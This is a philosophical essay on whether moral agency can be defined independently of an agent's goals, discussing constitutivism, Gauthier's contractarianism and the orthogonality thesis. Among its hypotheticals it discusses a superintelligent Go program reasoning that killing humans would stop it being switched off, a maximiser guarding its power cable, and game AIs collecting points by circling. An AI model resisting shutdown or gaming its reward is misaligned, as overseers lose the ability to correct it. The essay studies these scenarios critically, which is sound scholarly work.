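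Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Every other activity falls under it, including deciding to take up chess or give it up. It is also closed under reflection, a point Ferrero credits chiefly to the philosopher David Velleman. I can step outside chess to ask whether I should be playing, but if I ask whether I should be an agent, I am looking for reasons and preparing to act on them, which is what agents do. Velleman and Ferrero make the same point about a person considering suicide, who deliberates as an agent about whether to stop being one. So a supposed shmagent who argues with us is an agent. One that is indifferent to reasons can't argue, even if it can recite the objection.

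Enoch also suggests that someone could take part in agency under protest. A person forced at gunpoint to move chess pieces is only pretending to play. Ferrero answers that pretending is an intentional act, so nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

These are good replies to the claim that we could opt out, but they don't fully answer *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011), which argues that even if I can't avoid doing something, it doesn't follow that I *should* do it. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* instead argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems right in principle. A parent has reasons to feed their child, whether or not they had a reason to become one.

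But agency can be inescapable without being moral. Ferrero describes it as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons, and to ask for and give them, which a torturer can do too. He doesn't try to derive moral norms from it. Velleman thinks agents aim at something like understanding themselves, and claims only that this aim favours morality, not that it requires it. The more morality a constitutivist builds into agency, the easier it is to describe a being that lacks agency in that sense but still plans, bargains and explains itself. We could refuse to call the maximiser an agent, but we would then need another word for it, and we could still ask whether it is to blame for injuring people.

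### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the point of view of a being that values things, but denies that every such point of view leads to morality. She thinks what someone has reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. She discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who values torturing people above everything else, has made no factual mistakes, and has no conflicting values. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people.

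Many philosophers find this so repugnant that they reject her view. Street defends it by pointing out how unusual this Caligula would have to be. Cruel people in real life nearly always value other things, such as affection or admiration, and their cruelty conflicts with those values. If we imagine in full detail someone with no such conflicts, he starts to seem more like an alien than a man making a mistake. And even if he has a reason to torture people, the rest of us still have reasons to stop him.

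Street also defends the coherence of Derek Parfit's stranger character, a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony tomorrow over the mildest pain on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's readings of the case, on which the man's preferences change at midnight. On this reading, he works against himself, because on Monday he plans pain for Tuesday, when he will care about it. Caligula doesn't have this problem, since he wants the same thing every day. A constitutivist who wants to show that Caligula is incoherent has to find the contradiction somewhere other than in his preferences, which can meet all four conditions for having a utility function.

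Street's view leaves open whether Caligula is a moral agent. If he can recognise that his victims' pain counts morally against torturing them, he resembles the cruel nurse. If people have moral reasons only when their own values support them, then Caligula, like Harman's Martians, has none. Either way, the coherence of his values isn't evidence that his goals are good.

### Commitment without compliance

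Even if Gewirth or Korsgaard is right, there could still be wrongdoers, because an agent can be committed to doing something and not do it. A man who says that everyone should pay their taxes is committed to paying his own, but he may cheat.

For Gewirth, an agent is committed to whatever it can't deny without contradicting itself. A nurse who demands to be left alone while locking patients in their rooms is committed to respecting the patients' freedom and violates that commitment. The commitment would come from having purposes at all, so it would be the same for an agent with utility function *u* and an agent with 1 − *u*. Gewirth's argument would then show that cruel agents are irrational, but not that they don't exist, and it puts no limit on a moral agent's utility function.

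On Korsgaard's view, it is harder to count thoroughly bad people as agents. She compares a bad action to a badly built house. A house is meant to provide shelter, so one with a leaking roof is defective, while a pile of bricks that shelters nobody isn't a house at all. Similarly, an occasional liar is a defective agent. But Ferrero says that on constitutivist views, a *systematic* failure to be guided by the norms amounts to a loss of agency. Someone who was cruel on principle for forty years might then not be an agent at all.

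Korsgaard accepts that agency comes in degrees. However, *Agency’s Constitutive Normativity* finds a tension in her account between her view that agents author their actions and her use of the same norms both to describe agents and to judge them. Making agency a matter of degree in this way also creates a moral problem. If the worst people are the least fully agents, they are presumably also the least to blame, so Stalin would be less to blame than people who did far less wrong.

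Kant has a better way to account for bad people. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he says that everyone has both the moral law and self-love as incentives. A good person puts the moral law first and acts on self-love only when the law allows it, while an evil person puts self-love first and obeys the law only when it suits them. Kant thinks that even the worst person doesn't renounce the moral law in rebellion, and he denies that human beings have a devilish will, which would treat opposition to the law as an incentive in itself.

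We can roughly translate this into the weights we used for the amoralist, although Kant ranks the two incentives and doesn't weigh them. The weight an agent gives to an injury was *w* = *m* + *k*, where *m* is the part that comes from believing that injuring people is wrong. A devilish will has a negative *m*. If *m* is −2 and *k* is 0, the agent values nine paperclips and a wrongful injury at 9 + 2 = 11, and ten paperclips and no injury at 10, so it would give up a paperclip in order to do wrong. The beings in Kant's "nation of devils" don't have a devilish will in this sense, since they are merely selfish.

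If Kant is right about human beings, Stalin and the cruel nurse can be moral agents, because they put other things before morality. But a definition that *required* a positive *m* would exclude a being that does wrong because it is wrong. Such a being has to recognise what is wrong, probably as reliably as a good person does, so it would be strange to excuse it as not being a moral agent. John Silber, who introduced an English translation of the *Religion*, thought that Kant was mistaken even about human beings, and that people can knowingly defy the moral law.

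### Acting on what seems good

The guise of the good is an old thesis that we act intentionally only when we see something good in what we are doing. Elizabeth Anscombe defends a version of it in *Intention* (1957). If someone says he wants a saucer of mud, but insists that he wants it for nothing and that there is nothing desirable about it, we can't understand him. Anscombe thinks that even Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good", could explain what is good about this, namely that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit.

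Anscombe's version of the guise of the good requires only that an action seem desirable to the agent in some way. The cruel nurse can meet this requirement by finding it fun to have power over people. A version requiring that people always think their actions are *morally* good would be implausible, since plenty of people do things they believe are wrong. But something can seem good without being good, just as believing that the Earth is flat doesn't make it even slightly true. The thesis therefore describes how agents regard their goals, but leaves open whether those goals have any merit.

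Velleman, in a 1992 paper also called *The Guise of the Good*, objects that Anscombe's Satan is too sentimental, because he can want evil only by finding something good in it. A person in despair may want to do something precisely because it seems worthless or destructive. If Velleman is right, the thesis is false and can't limit anyone's goals. If Anscombe is right, the exchange test only requires that when we give the kind nurse the cruel nurse's goals, we also change what seems desirable to the nurse, just as we had to exchange the Deferential Wife's approval of serving along with her wish to serve.

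### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The exchange test also assumes that a being with the same abilities and different goals could exist. Bostrom (2012) defends a similar claim, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For instance, a highly intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

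The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely or easy to build, and Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong excludes such cases and defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with nearly any goal, as long as the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence and isn't too complex, as a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would be.

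Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that is extremely good at maximising whatever reward signal it is given. AIXI can't exist, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But if a being like it wanted to achieve some goal in our world, it could presumably design a real agent that pursued the goal well. Someone who rejects the thesis must therefore say that for some goal, even an unlimited designer would fail to build an efficient agent, and so would a highly motivated human society with a million years and vast resources. These are very strong claims, but Armstrong doesn't think he has proved the thesis for the machines we could actually build.

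Armstrong also describes something very like the exchange test. He imagines copying the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poor countries into a computer, then replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is speculative. The replacement would be easy in a machine that stored its utility function separately, but human minds don't seem to work that way.

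The orthogonality thesis, even if true, doesn't guarantee that every exchange is possible. Suppose we separate two of the abilities in *c*: *p*, how well a being plans, and *e*, how well it understands morality. According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly every combination of *p* and *u* is possible. But to test a definition of moral agency, we need nearly every combination of *p*, *e* and *u* to be possible. There could be brilliant planners with every sort of goal even if all those that understood morality were kind.

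Bostrom writes that there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. He says the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent could be a perfect planner without the faculty needed to comprehend those facts. But such a being may not be a moral agent, so anyone who relies on the exchange test has to defend a stronger thesis than Bostrom's.

Weaker versions of the thesis help even less. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to be roughly that skill at planning doesn't guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. This may be reason enough to worry about what goals an AI system will have, but it doesn't show that every combination of planning skill and goals is possible.

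### Would an intelligent being rethink its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They doubt it holds for general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back and ask what matters. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that a person brought up to care only about paperclips could reflect on this goal and revise it, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

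Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program would reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

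Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could think about all these things. But being able to consider a claim doesn't mean concluding that it is true. More intelligent beings, for example, are *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" means something else, such as "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program can agree that keeping the promise is better and still ask why it should care.

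Häggström also thinks that a paperclip maximiser would normally keep its goal, because it would judge any new goal by the number of paperclips it led to. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees and ends up with a better goal, but it does so because 10¹⁷ paperclips is more than it could expect by refusing.

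Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that a superintelligent being can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. He also says that Müller and Cannon can be right only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and anyone who knows them acts on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

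The argument that every agent must have moral goals depends on both moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65.35% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards realism and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 6.53% (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) and 41.18% held both views. We would expect about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. The argument also requires stronger motivation than most internalists believe moral judgements provide, since an agent can be slightly motivated to avoid injuring someone and do it anyway.

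Dung also replies that being good at moral reasoning doesn't make a being want to do what is right. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. Dung adds that strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how intelligent beings will behave. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist can say that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, though Dung remarks that this isn't comforting.

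Both replies work well against the claim that a superintelligence would have to be safe, but the second gives less support to a definition of moral agency that is independent of goals. If strong internalism is true, the machine that kills everyone has made no moral judgements, so by most definitions it isn't a moral agent and we couldn't blame it, even though we should be just as afraid of it.

Dung also cites existing AI systems as evidence that skill can serve a pointless goal. Developers can train similar systems to maximise very different reward functions, and some game-playing programs have collected points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks whatever reward function they used. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* suggests why such a system might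 keep a pointless goal. An agent can acquire new beliefs by observing the world, but its new desires have to come from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compared the behaviour of language models with that of machines in science fiction. It found that the models agreed closely with human judgements and concluded that the results appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems approaching general intelligence seem to acquire common sense naturally. This is weak evidence because language models learn from human writing and developers then train them to behave well, so we would expect them to share many human judgements even if the thesis is true. A few well-behaved systems also can't show that badly behaved ones are impossible.

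*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be completely separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved beings to care about food and safety, but little reason to expect them to be kind, since a cruel animal can also survive and flourish. Machines also don't have to get their goals from evolution.

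In contrast, *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the thesis by distinguishing intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, from wisdom, the ability to question whether the goal is worth pursuing. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would instead say that a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent. This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "intelligent", and on either usage we still need to know whether a being could question its goals, understand the moral objections to them, and keep them anyway.

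Sekatskaya thinks that if there are objective moral values, an AI system that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them, whether or not its designers want it to. But she also says that we can blame people only because they are able to break moral rules. These claims are compatible if an agent can adopt a value without always acting on it. Even then, some torturers may understand morality and never adopt its values. They would be counterexamples to the first claim unless we said that they aren't genuine moral agents, in which case we couldn't blame them.

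### Does enough knowledge make a being good?

Michele Campolo, who writes about machine ethics, argues that any *conscious* agent, meaning one that can feel good or bad, acts morally if it has enough knowledge. Such an agent learns to reason well, because true beliefs are generally useful. It also learns from experience that intense suffering seems to matter more than almost anything else, and that other beings can suffer in the same way. Campolo thinks it will then try to prevent suffering in others as well as in itself.

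Campolo supports this with a thought experiment. In the first case, you will soon suffer terribly unless you press a button, and you have plenty of time to think calmly about it. In the second, pressing the button would save a stranger instead, and you won't feel guilty if you don't press it or pleased if you do. Campolo expects most readers to press the button in both cases, for much the same reason.

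They probably would, but most readers already care about strangers. The thought experiment removes the feelings that would follow from each choice but leaves the reader's values in place. Caligula could know from experience exactly what agony is like, know that the stranger will feel the same, and still not press the button. Campolo has to show that Caligula is missing some piece of knowledge, and it is hard to say what it could be.

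Campolo also has an argument for agents that suspect nothing matters. If nothing matters, they lose nothing by acting morally, and if suffering does matter, they gain a great deal. So even a small chance that suffering matters should be enough to guide their choices. But suppose that an agent gives a probability of *q* to the view that preventing suffering is good and *r* to the view that it is equally bad. If *V* is the amount at stake, the expected value of preventing the suffering is

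*qV* − *rV* = (*q* − *r*)*V*

This is positive only if *q* is greater than *r*. Campolo thinks it is, because nearly every moral and religious tradition treats suffering as bad. That is reasonable evidence for humans, but an agent with very different values might say those traditions show only what humans happen to care about.

Campolo calls the argument speculative and suggests testing it by building an AI system without any moral instructions, giving it enough knowledge, and seeing whether it starts to act morally. Current language models can't provide a clean test because the human writing they learn from is full of moral instructions.

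## Is it enough that an agent can keep agreements?

Caligula might know exactly what agony is and still want to torture people, but he might also promise to stop if he got enough in return. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant claims that even a race of devils could found a state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for its own protection but would secretly exempt itself from them if it could. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against one another, so that they behave as if they had no such aims. Kant adds that such a state can force someone to be a good citizen without making them a good person.

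Contractarians hold that moral rules are terms of agreement that self-interested people would accept if others accepted them too. This suggests defining a moral agent as a being that can pursue its goals, whatever they are, within limits that others can accept.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most developed theory of this kind. Moore's *Gauthier's contractarian morality* quotes Gauthier's claim that morality is a "rational constraint" that we can derive from non-moral premises about rational choice. He starts with agents that maximise expected utility and take no interest in one another. Kant's devils obey because the state would otherwise punish them, much as the paperclip maximiser avoided injuring people when a court would fine it. Gauthier wants to show that rational agents would keep their agreements even when nobody would punish them for cheating.

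### A day with two presses

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has a neighbour that wants only staples, and each owns a press that would be more useful to the other. In a day, the maximiser's press can make one box of paperclips or two boxes of staples, and the neighbour's press can make one box of staples or two boxes of paperclips. Each has to decide whether to lend its press for the day, without knowing what the other has decided. Their utilities are the number of boxes they get, with the maximiser's first:

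| | Neighbour lends | Neighbour keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser lends | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Maximiser keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The maximiser gets one more box by keeping its press, whatever the neighbour does. The same is true for the neighbour, so both keep their presses and get one box each, although they would have had two each if both had lent them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the name with a story about two people arrested for robbing a bank. Each is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

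Promising to lend doesn't solve the problem, because each side still gains by breaking the promise. Taking turns doesn't help either. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together, but once the first field is harvested, its owner has no reason to help with the second. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help with the first, so both lose their harvests.

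Gauthier calls an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility a *straightforward maximiser*. A *constrained maximiser* sticks to a joint plan even when it could do better by cheating, as long as the plan is fair and it expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. If two farmers agree to help each other harvest, a constrained maximiser whose crop is already in will still help the other. But it won't help first if it expects the other farmer not to return the help. Someone who keeps promises only to protect their reputation is still a straightforward maximiser, because they are choosing whatever they expect to benefit them most.

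Gauthier judges whether a plan is fair by comparing how much each side gives up, as a share of the most it could have gained. Suppose a joint project could bring the maximiser up to 10 extra boxes or the neighbour up to 20, and each box for the maximiser costs the neighbour two. If they settle on 5 and 10, each gives up half. If the maximiser insisted on 8, the neighbour would get only 4 and would give up 80%. Gauthier's rule is to make the largest share that either side gives up as small as possible, so they should settle on 5 and 10. In 2013 he stopped treating the problem as bargaining between maximisers and instead described rational agents as cooperators who don't want to waste possible gains. His new rule is to make the smallest share of potential gain that anyone receives as large as possible, which still gives 5 and 10 here.

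### When does constraint pay?

If nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart, straightforward maximisers would do better, because they would take 3 boxes from every trusting partner. If everybody could tell, constrained maximisers would get 2 boxes from each other, and straightforward ones would never get more than 1. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, see what we are disposed to do.

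*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that the idea of completely transparent decision procedures is logically inconsistent. For example, if one player plans to copy the other's move and the other plans to do the opposite of the first player's move, no pair of moves fits both plans. But it also offers a consistent model of partial transparency in which players cooperate conditionally.

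Gauthier calculates how translucent agents have to be for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers and an agent meets someone at random. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *p*, in which case both lend. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one with probability *q*, in which case it lends and the other doesn't. In all other cases, both keep their presses and get 1 box.

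A constrained maximiser therefore starts with 1 box, gains a second with probability *rp*, and loses the first with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser also starts with 1 box, and gains two more whenever it fools a constrained partner, which has probability *rq*. Their expected utilities are:

Constrained: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

Straightforward: 1 + 2*rq*

Constraint pays when the first is greater than the second, which means that *rp* > (1 − *r*)*q* + 2*rq*. The right-hand side simplifies to (1 + *r*)*q*, and dividing both sides by *rq* gives

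*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

If half the population is constrained, for example, constraint does better only if two constrained maximisers recognise each other more than three times as often as a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. The table shows one case where constraint does better and two where it doesn't.

| Share constrained (*r*) | Recognition (*p*) | Deception (*q*) | Constrained maximiser gets | Straightforward maximiser gets |
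|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.08 |

In the second row, the straightforward maximisers are better liars. In the third, there are too few constrained maximisers to cooperate with.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the calculation by including accidental exploitation, which could happen if one constrained maximiser trusted another that didn't trust it back. But Franssen objects that the argument may apply only to a single agent joining a population that follows fixed rules. This is a serious problem for a theory about agreements between rational agents, because if everybody is choosing what kind of agent to be, nobody can treat *r* as given. With the probabilities in the first row, constraint is the better choice only if more than a third of the others choose it, so a population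 of straightforward maximisers could stay that way forever, even though everyone would do better if they all changed.

### Danielson's programs

Computer programs can be more transparent than people, because one program can read another's code. The "moral robots" in *Artificial Morality* (Danielson, 1992) are programs that outperform amoral competitors in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each robot is a procedure for choosing a move, and it can run its opponent's code to find out what the opponent would do.

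A program that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate in return is harder to write than it sounds, because if each program starts by running the other, they may loop forever without making a move. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it isn't obvious how such a program should play against a copy of itself. Danielson wrote an approximation to Gauthier's constrained maximiser that cooperates with its copies. He also wrote a *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates only with players that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected, so it takes advantage of players that always cooperate.

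We can use the encyclopedia's description of these programs to see how they would score with the numbers from the two presses. Each row shows what a program gets against each opponent, including a copy of itself:

| Program | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs constrained | vs reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
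| Constrained | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The result depends on the other players. With three unconditional cooperators instead of one, the program that always defects gets 12 and the constrained maximiser gets only 11. The reciprocal cooperator still wins, with 14.

The reciprocal cooperator's success is awkward for Gauthier, because he argues for constraint on the grounds that it benefits the agent, and exploiting people who will cooperate anyway benefits the agent more. Danielson follows his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one called "A Moral Monster?", a reasonable question about an agent that cheats only the people who would never cheat it.

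The programs also show that the ability to keep agreements isn't enough for moral agency. A few pages of code can check whether an opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if so, without understanding what a promise is or why it might be wrong to break one. Calling such a program a moral agent would repeat the problem with Floridi and Sanders's spam filter. If the ability to keep agreements is part of moral agency, the agent also has to understand what it is doing.

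### Which goals give a reason to cooperate?

The programs would play the same way if their points stood for paperclips, staples or lives saved. The ability to bind oneself seems independent of one's goals. But Gauthier also claims that binding oneself is *rational*, and whether it is depends on the utility function.

So far, the maximiser has been indifferent to its neighbour's staples. Suppose instead that it wanted the neighbour to fail as much as it wanted paperclips, so that its utility was its own boxes minus the neighbour's. Or suppose it was kind and added the neighbour's boxes to its own. Using the same presses, its utilities would be:

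| Attitude to the neighbour | Both lend | Both keep | Only the neighbour lends | Only the maximiser lends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Spiteful | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Kind | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The spiteful maximiser gains nothing from an agreement, because a day when both lend is no better for it than a day when both keep their presses. The kind maximiser doesn't need to constrain itself, since lending is best for it whatever the neighbour does. Only the indifferent one has a reason to bind itself. If a moral agent had to benefit from constraining itself, neither the spiteful nor the kind maximiser would be one, at least when this was the only choice they faced.

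Milder spite makes constraint less attractive without ruling it out. If the maximiser subtracts only half of the neighbour's boxes, it values the outcome at 1 when both lend and 0.5 when both keep. With half the population constrained and *p* at 0.8, the indifferent maximiser does better by being constrained as long as others fool it less than about 27% of the time. For the mildly spiteful one, the limit is about 9%. So in many situations it is rational for an indifferent agent to keep agreements but not for a spiteful one.

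According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier and the political philosopher John Rawls argue that envy and spite are irrational because they make mutually beneficial cooperation impossible. The entry notes that such feelings are common, so this argument greatly narrows the theory's scope. The argument would also be a poor basis for defining moral agency, because it would excuse the cruel nurse for wanting patients to suffer.

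A better definition requires only the *ability* to keep agreements. The spiteful maximiser could lend its press if it had promised to, even though it has no reason to make the promise. Its goals explain why it never uses this ability. Similarly, Gudmunsen's wily agent can respond to moral reasons but always refuses.

This only works if constraint belongs to *c*, the part of an agent that stays the same when we exchange its goals. Suppose that a utility function describes everything an agent is disposed to choose. An agent that keeps its promise and gets 2 boxes when it could have had 3 must then prefer keeping the promise, so its constraint is part of its utility function. Gauthier needs the utility function to describe what the agent wants from the outcome, and constraint to be part of how the agent gets from those wants to a decision. That is a reasonable way to describe people, who often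 say they would rather not do what they promised and then do it. But it means that a constrained maximiser doesn't always maximise its utility.

### Hume's knave

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is a good general rule but breaks it whenever he can profit without getting caught. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an argument that would convince such a person.

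Gauthier replies that the knave has overlooked how translucent he is. Other people will often recognise what he is like and refuse to deal with him, so he will miss the benefits of cooperation. But this depends on how well he lies. In the second row of the table above, the knave gets 1.4 boxes and the honest agent gets 1.2. Gauthier would have to admit that the knave has chosen well if the people he deals with are easy to fool.

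Even if an agent benefits from becoming a constrained maximiser, it may not be rational for it to act like one when the time comes. Suppose someone offers you a million dollars to take a pill that will make you refuse to use stairs for a day. It may be rational to take the pill, but if your house catches fire that afternoon, staying upstairs is still a terrible decision. Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He could reply that you get the million dollars for taking the pill, whatever you do later, whereas people cooperate with you only because they expect you to keep your word. The cases do differ in this way, but once the neighbour has lent its press, the maximiser can no longer gain anything by lending its own.

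The philosopher Jean Hampton found a similar difficulty in Hobbes's version of the social contract. If rational people can't cooperate before they make a contract because each would gain by cheating, they have the same reason to cheat afterwards. Gauthier's constrained maximisers avoid this difficulty because they reason differently from Hobbes's people. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Moehler objects that this builds morality into Gauthier's account of practical reasoning, when Gauthier aimed to derive morality from non-moral premises.

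### Is prudence moral?

The cruel nurse might agree with a colleague to treat all patients promptly in exchange for help with the paperwork, then break the agreement one night and leave a patient in pain. On Gauthier's theory, the nurse seems to have misjudged what kind of character would serve the nurse's own interests, and the patient's pain hardly matters to why this was a mistake. Nicholas Southwood objects that contractarianism gives wrongdoers reason to be annoyed with themselves for acting irrationally, but no reason to feel guilty.

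Gauthier's account of the "liberal individual" is a partial answer. He thinks people who live under fair and beneficial arrangements come to value them and to care about those they share them with. Someone might join an orchestra to improve their own playing, for example, and end up caring about the other players. The encyclopedia also points out that the interests of others already affect what counts as a fair bargain. But the liberal individual has a human psychology, and nothing in Gauthier's calculation would make the paperclip maximiser care about its neighbour, however many successful exchanges they had.

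This is a stronger objection to Gauthier's theory of morality than to a definition of moral agency. A moral agent doesn't need good motives, but it must be *able* to act for moral reasons, which is different from being able to keep a profitable agreement. Nelkin's creature that enjoys pleasing people could keep agreements reliably without understanding that anyone had a claim on it.

### Agents that need nobody

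An agent has a reason to accept terms only if it has something to gain from the other side. Suppose the maximiser becomes strong enough to take the neighbour's press by force. It can then make 3 boxes of paperclips every day, whatever the neighbour wants, while an agreement to lend would leave it with only 2.

Gauthier tries to limit the use of force with a principle he adapts from John Locke. Nobody may come to the bargain with advantages they gained by making others worse off. If the maximiser has stolen the press, the bargain should start from the situation before the theft. Gauthier argues that people won't reliably keep agreements that others forced on them, so agents who want stable cooperation have a reason to respect this limit. But the maximiser doesn't want cooperation, so it lacks this reason. And according to the encyclopedia, even without past theft or violence, differences in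 natural talent could let some people dominate others.

The same problem affects people with severe disabilities, animals, and others who have little to offer. Some contractarians reply that almost anyone can contribute something if others make suitable arrangements, and that trust is itself a contribution. Others suggest that people can protect third parties they care about through the agreements they make. In one example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. This protects Rosko only because Bob cares about him and has something that Jane wants.

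These cases are mainly about moral patients, but they also show why moral agency shouldn't depend on bargaining power. A nurse who becomes paralysed may have nothing left to offer the hospital, but can still make promises, lie about a colleague, and feel guilty about it. A tyrant who has no rivals left and no longer needs anyone is still a moral agent too. If moral agency requires only the ability to accept terms, both qualify, because neither has lost that ability.

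### Having the authority to demand something

Stephen Darwall thinks a moral agent needs to recognise other people's authority to make demands, which Gauthier's calculation leaves out. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, he argues that moral obligation, responsibility and the idea of a moral agent all involve "second-personal" reasons. These reasons depend on someone's authority to demand something of you, and they make you accountable to that person.

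One of Darwall's examples is a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. The private's reason for doing them is that the sergeant is entitled to give the order, not that push-ups are healthy or that the sergeant will be angry otherwise. A private who ignores the order makes a mistake and also wrongs the sergeant. In *The Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall calls such reasons "authority- rather than outcome-regarding".

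A constrained maximiser can keep every agreement without responding to any reason of this kind. If the neighbour says, "You promised", the maximiser can treat this only as information that the neighbour expects it to lend and will lend too. If the neighbour cheats, the maximiser can stop lending without thinking that the neighbour has wronged it. Darwall argues that when we make demands of one another, we commit ourselves to recognising an equal authority in everyone who can take part in such relations. But the maximiser can use offers and threats instead of demands, just as it could guard its power cable without believing that anyone ought to leave the cable alone. Darwall's argument therefore shows, at most, what beings who already make moral demands are committed to.

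Moral agency plausibly requires only the ability to recognise a demand as legitimate and to act on it for that reason. Requiring agents to comply with legitimate demands would exclude the cruel nurse, who can understand that a patient is entitled to ask for painkillers and still ignore the request. If Darwall's requirement is only this ability, it is value-neutral, and it explains better than Gauthier's why the patient has a complaint against the nurse.

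It is less clear whether a being with a fixed utility function could meet this condition. A function that only counts paperclips gives no weight to anyone's authority, so the maximiser would need some way to act on a demand independently of its goals. Gauthier's constrained maximiser has something similar, because it can keep its word even when breaking it would bring more paperclips. But it constrains itself only with partners it expects to gain from, whereas a patient has a right to painkillers even with nothing to offer the nurse.

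## Can responsibility be computed for any utility function?

Some researchers define responsibility and agency with formulas. If a formula takes a utility function as an input, we can do the exchange test numerically by putting in a different utility function and calculating what changes.

We could define moral agents by starting with a definition of agents and adding whatever else moral agents need. But the simplest formal definition of an agent, as anything that maximises a utility function, includes everything.

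### Everything maximises something

An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to every history of the room in which the heating behaves like this, and 0 to every other history. The thermostat maximises this function because it always gets 1. If it breaks and leaves the heating on all summer, it maximises a different function, which assigns 1 to histories in which the heating stays on all summer. The same construction works for a creature that only twitches, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. It also works for a rock, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) describes as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

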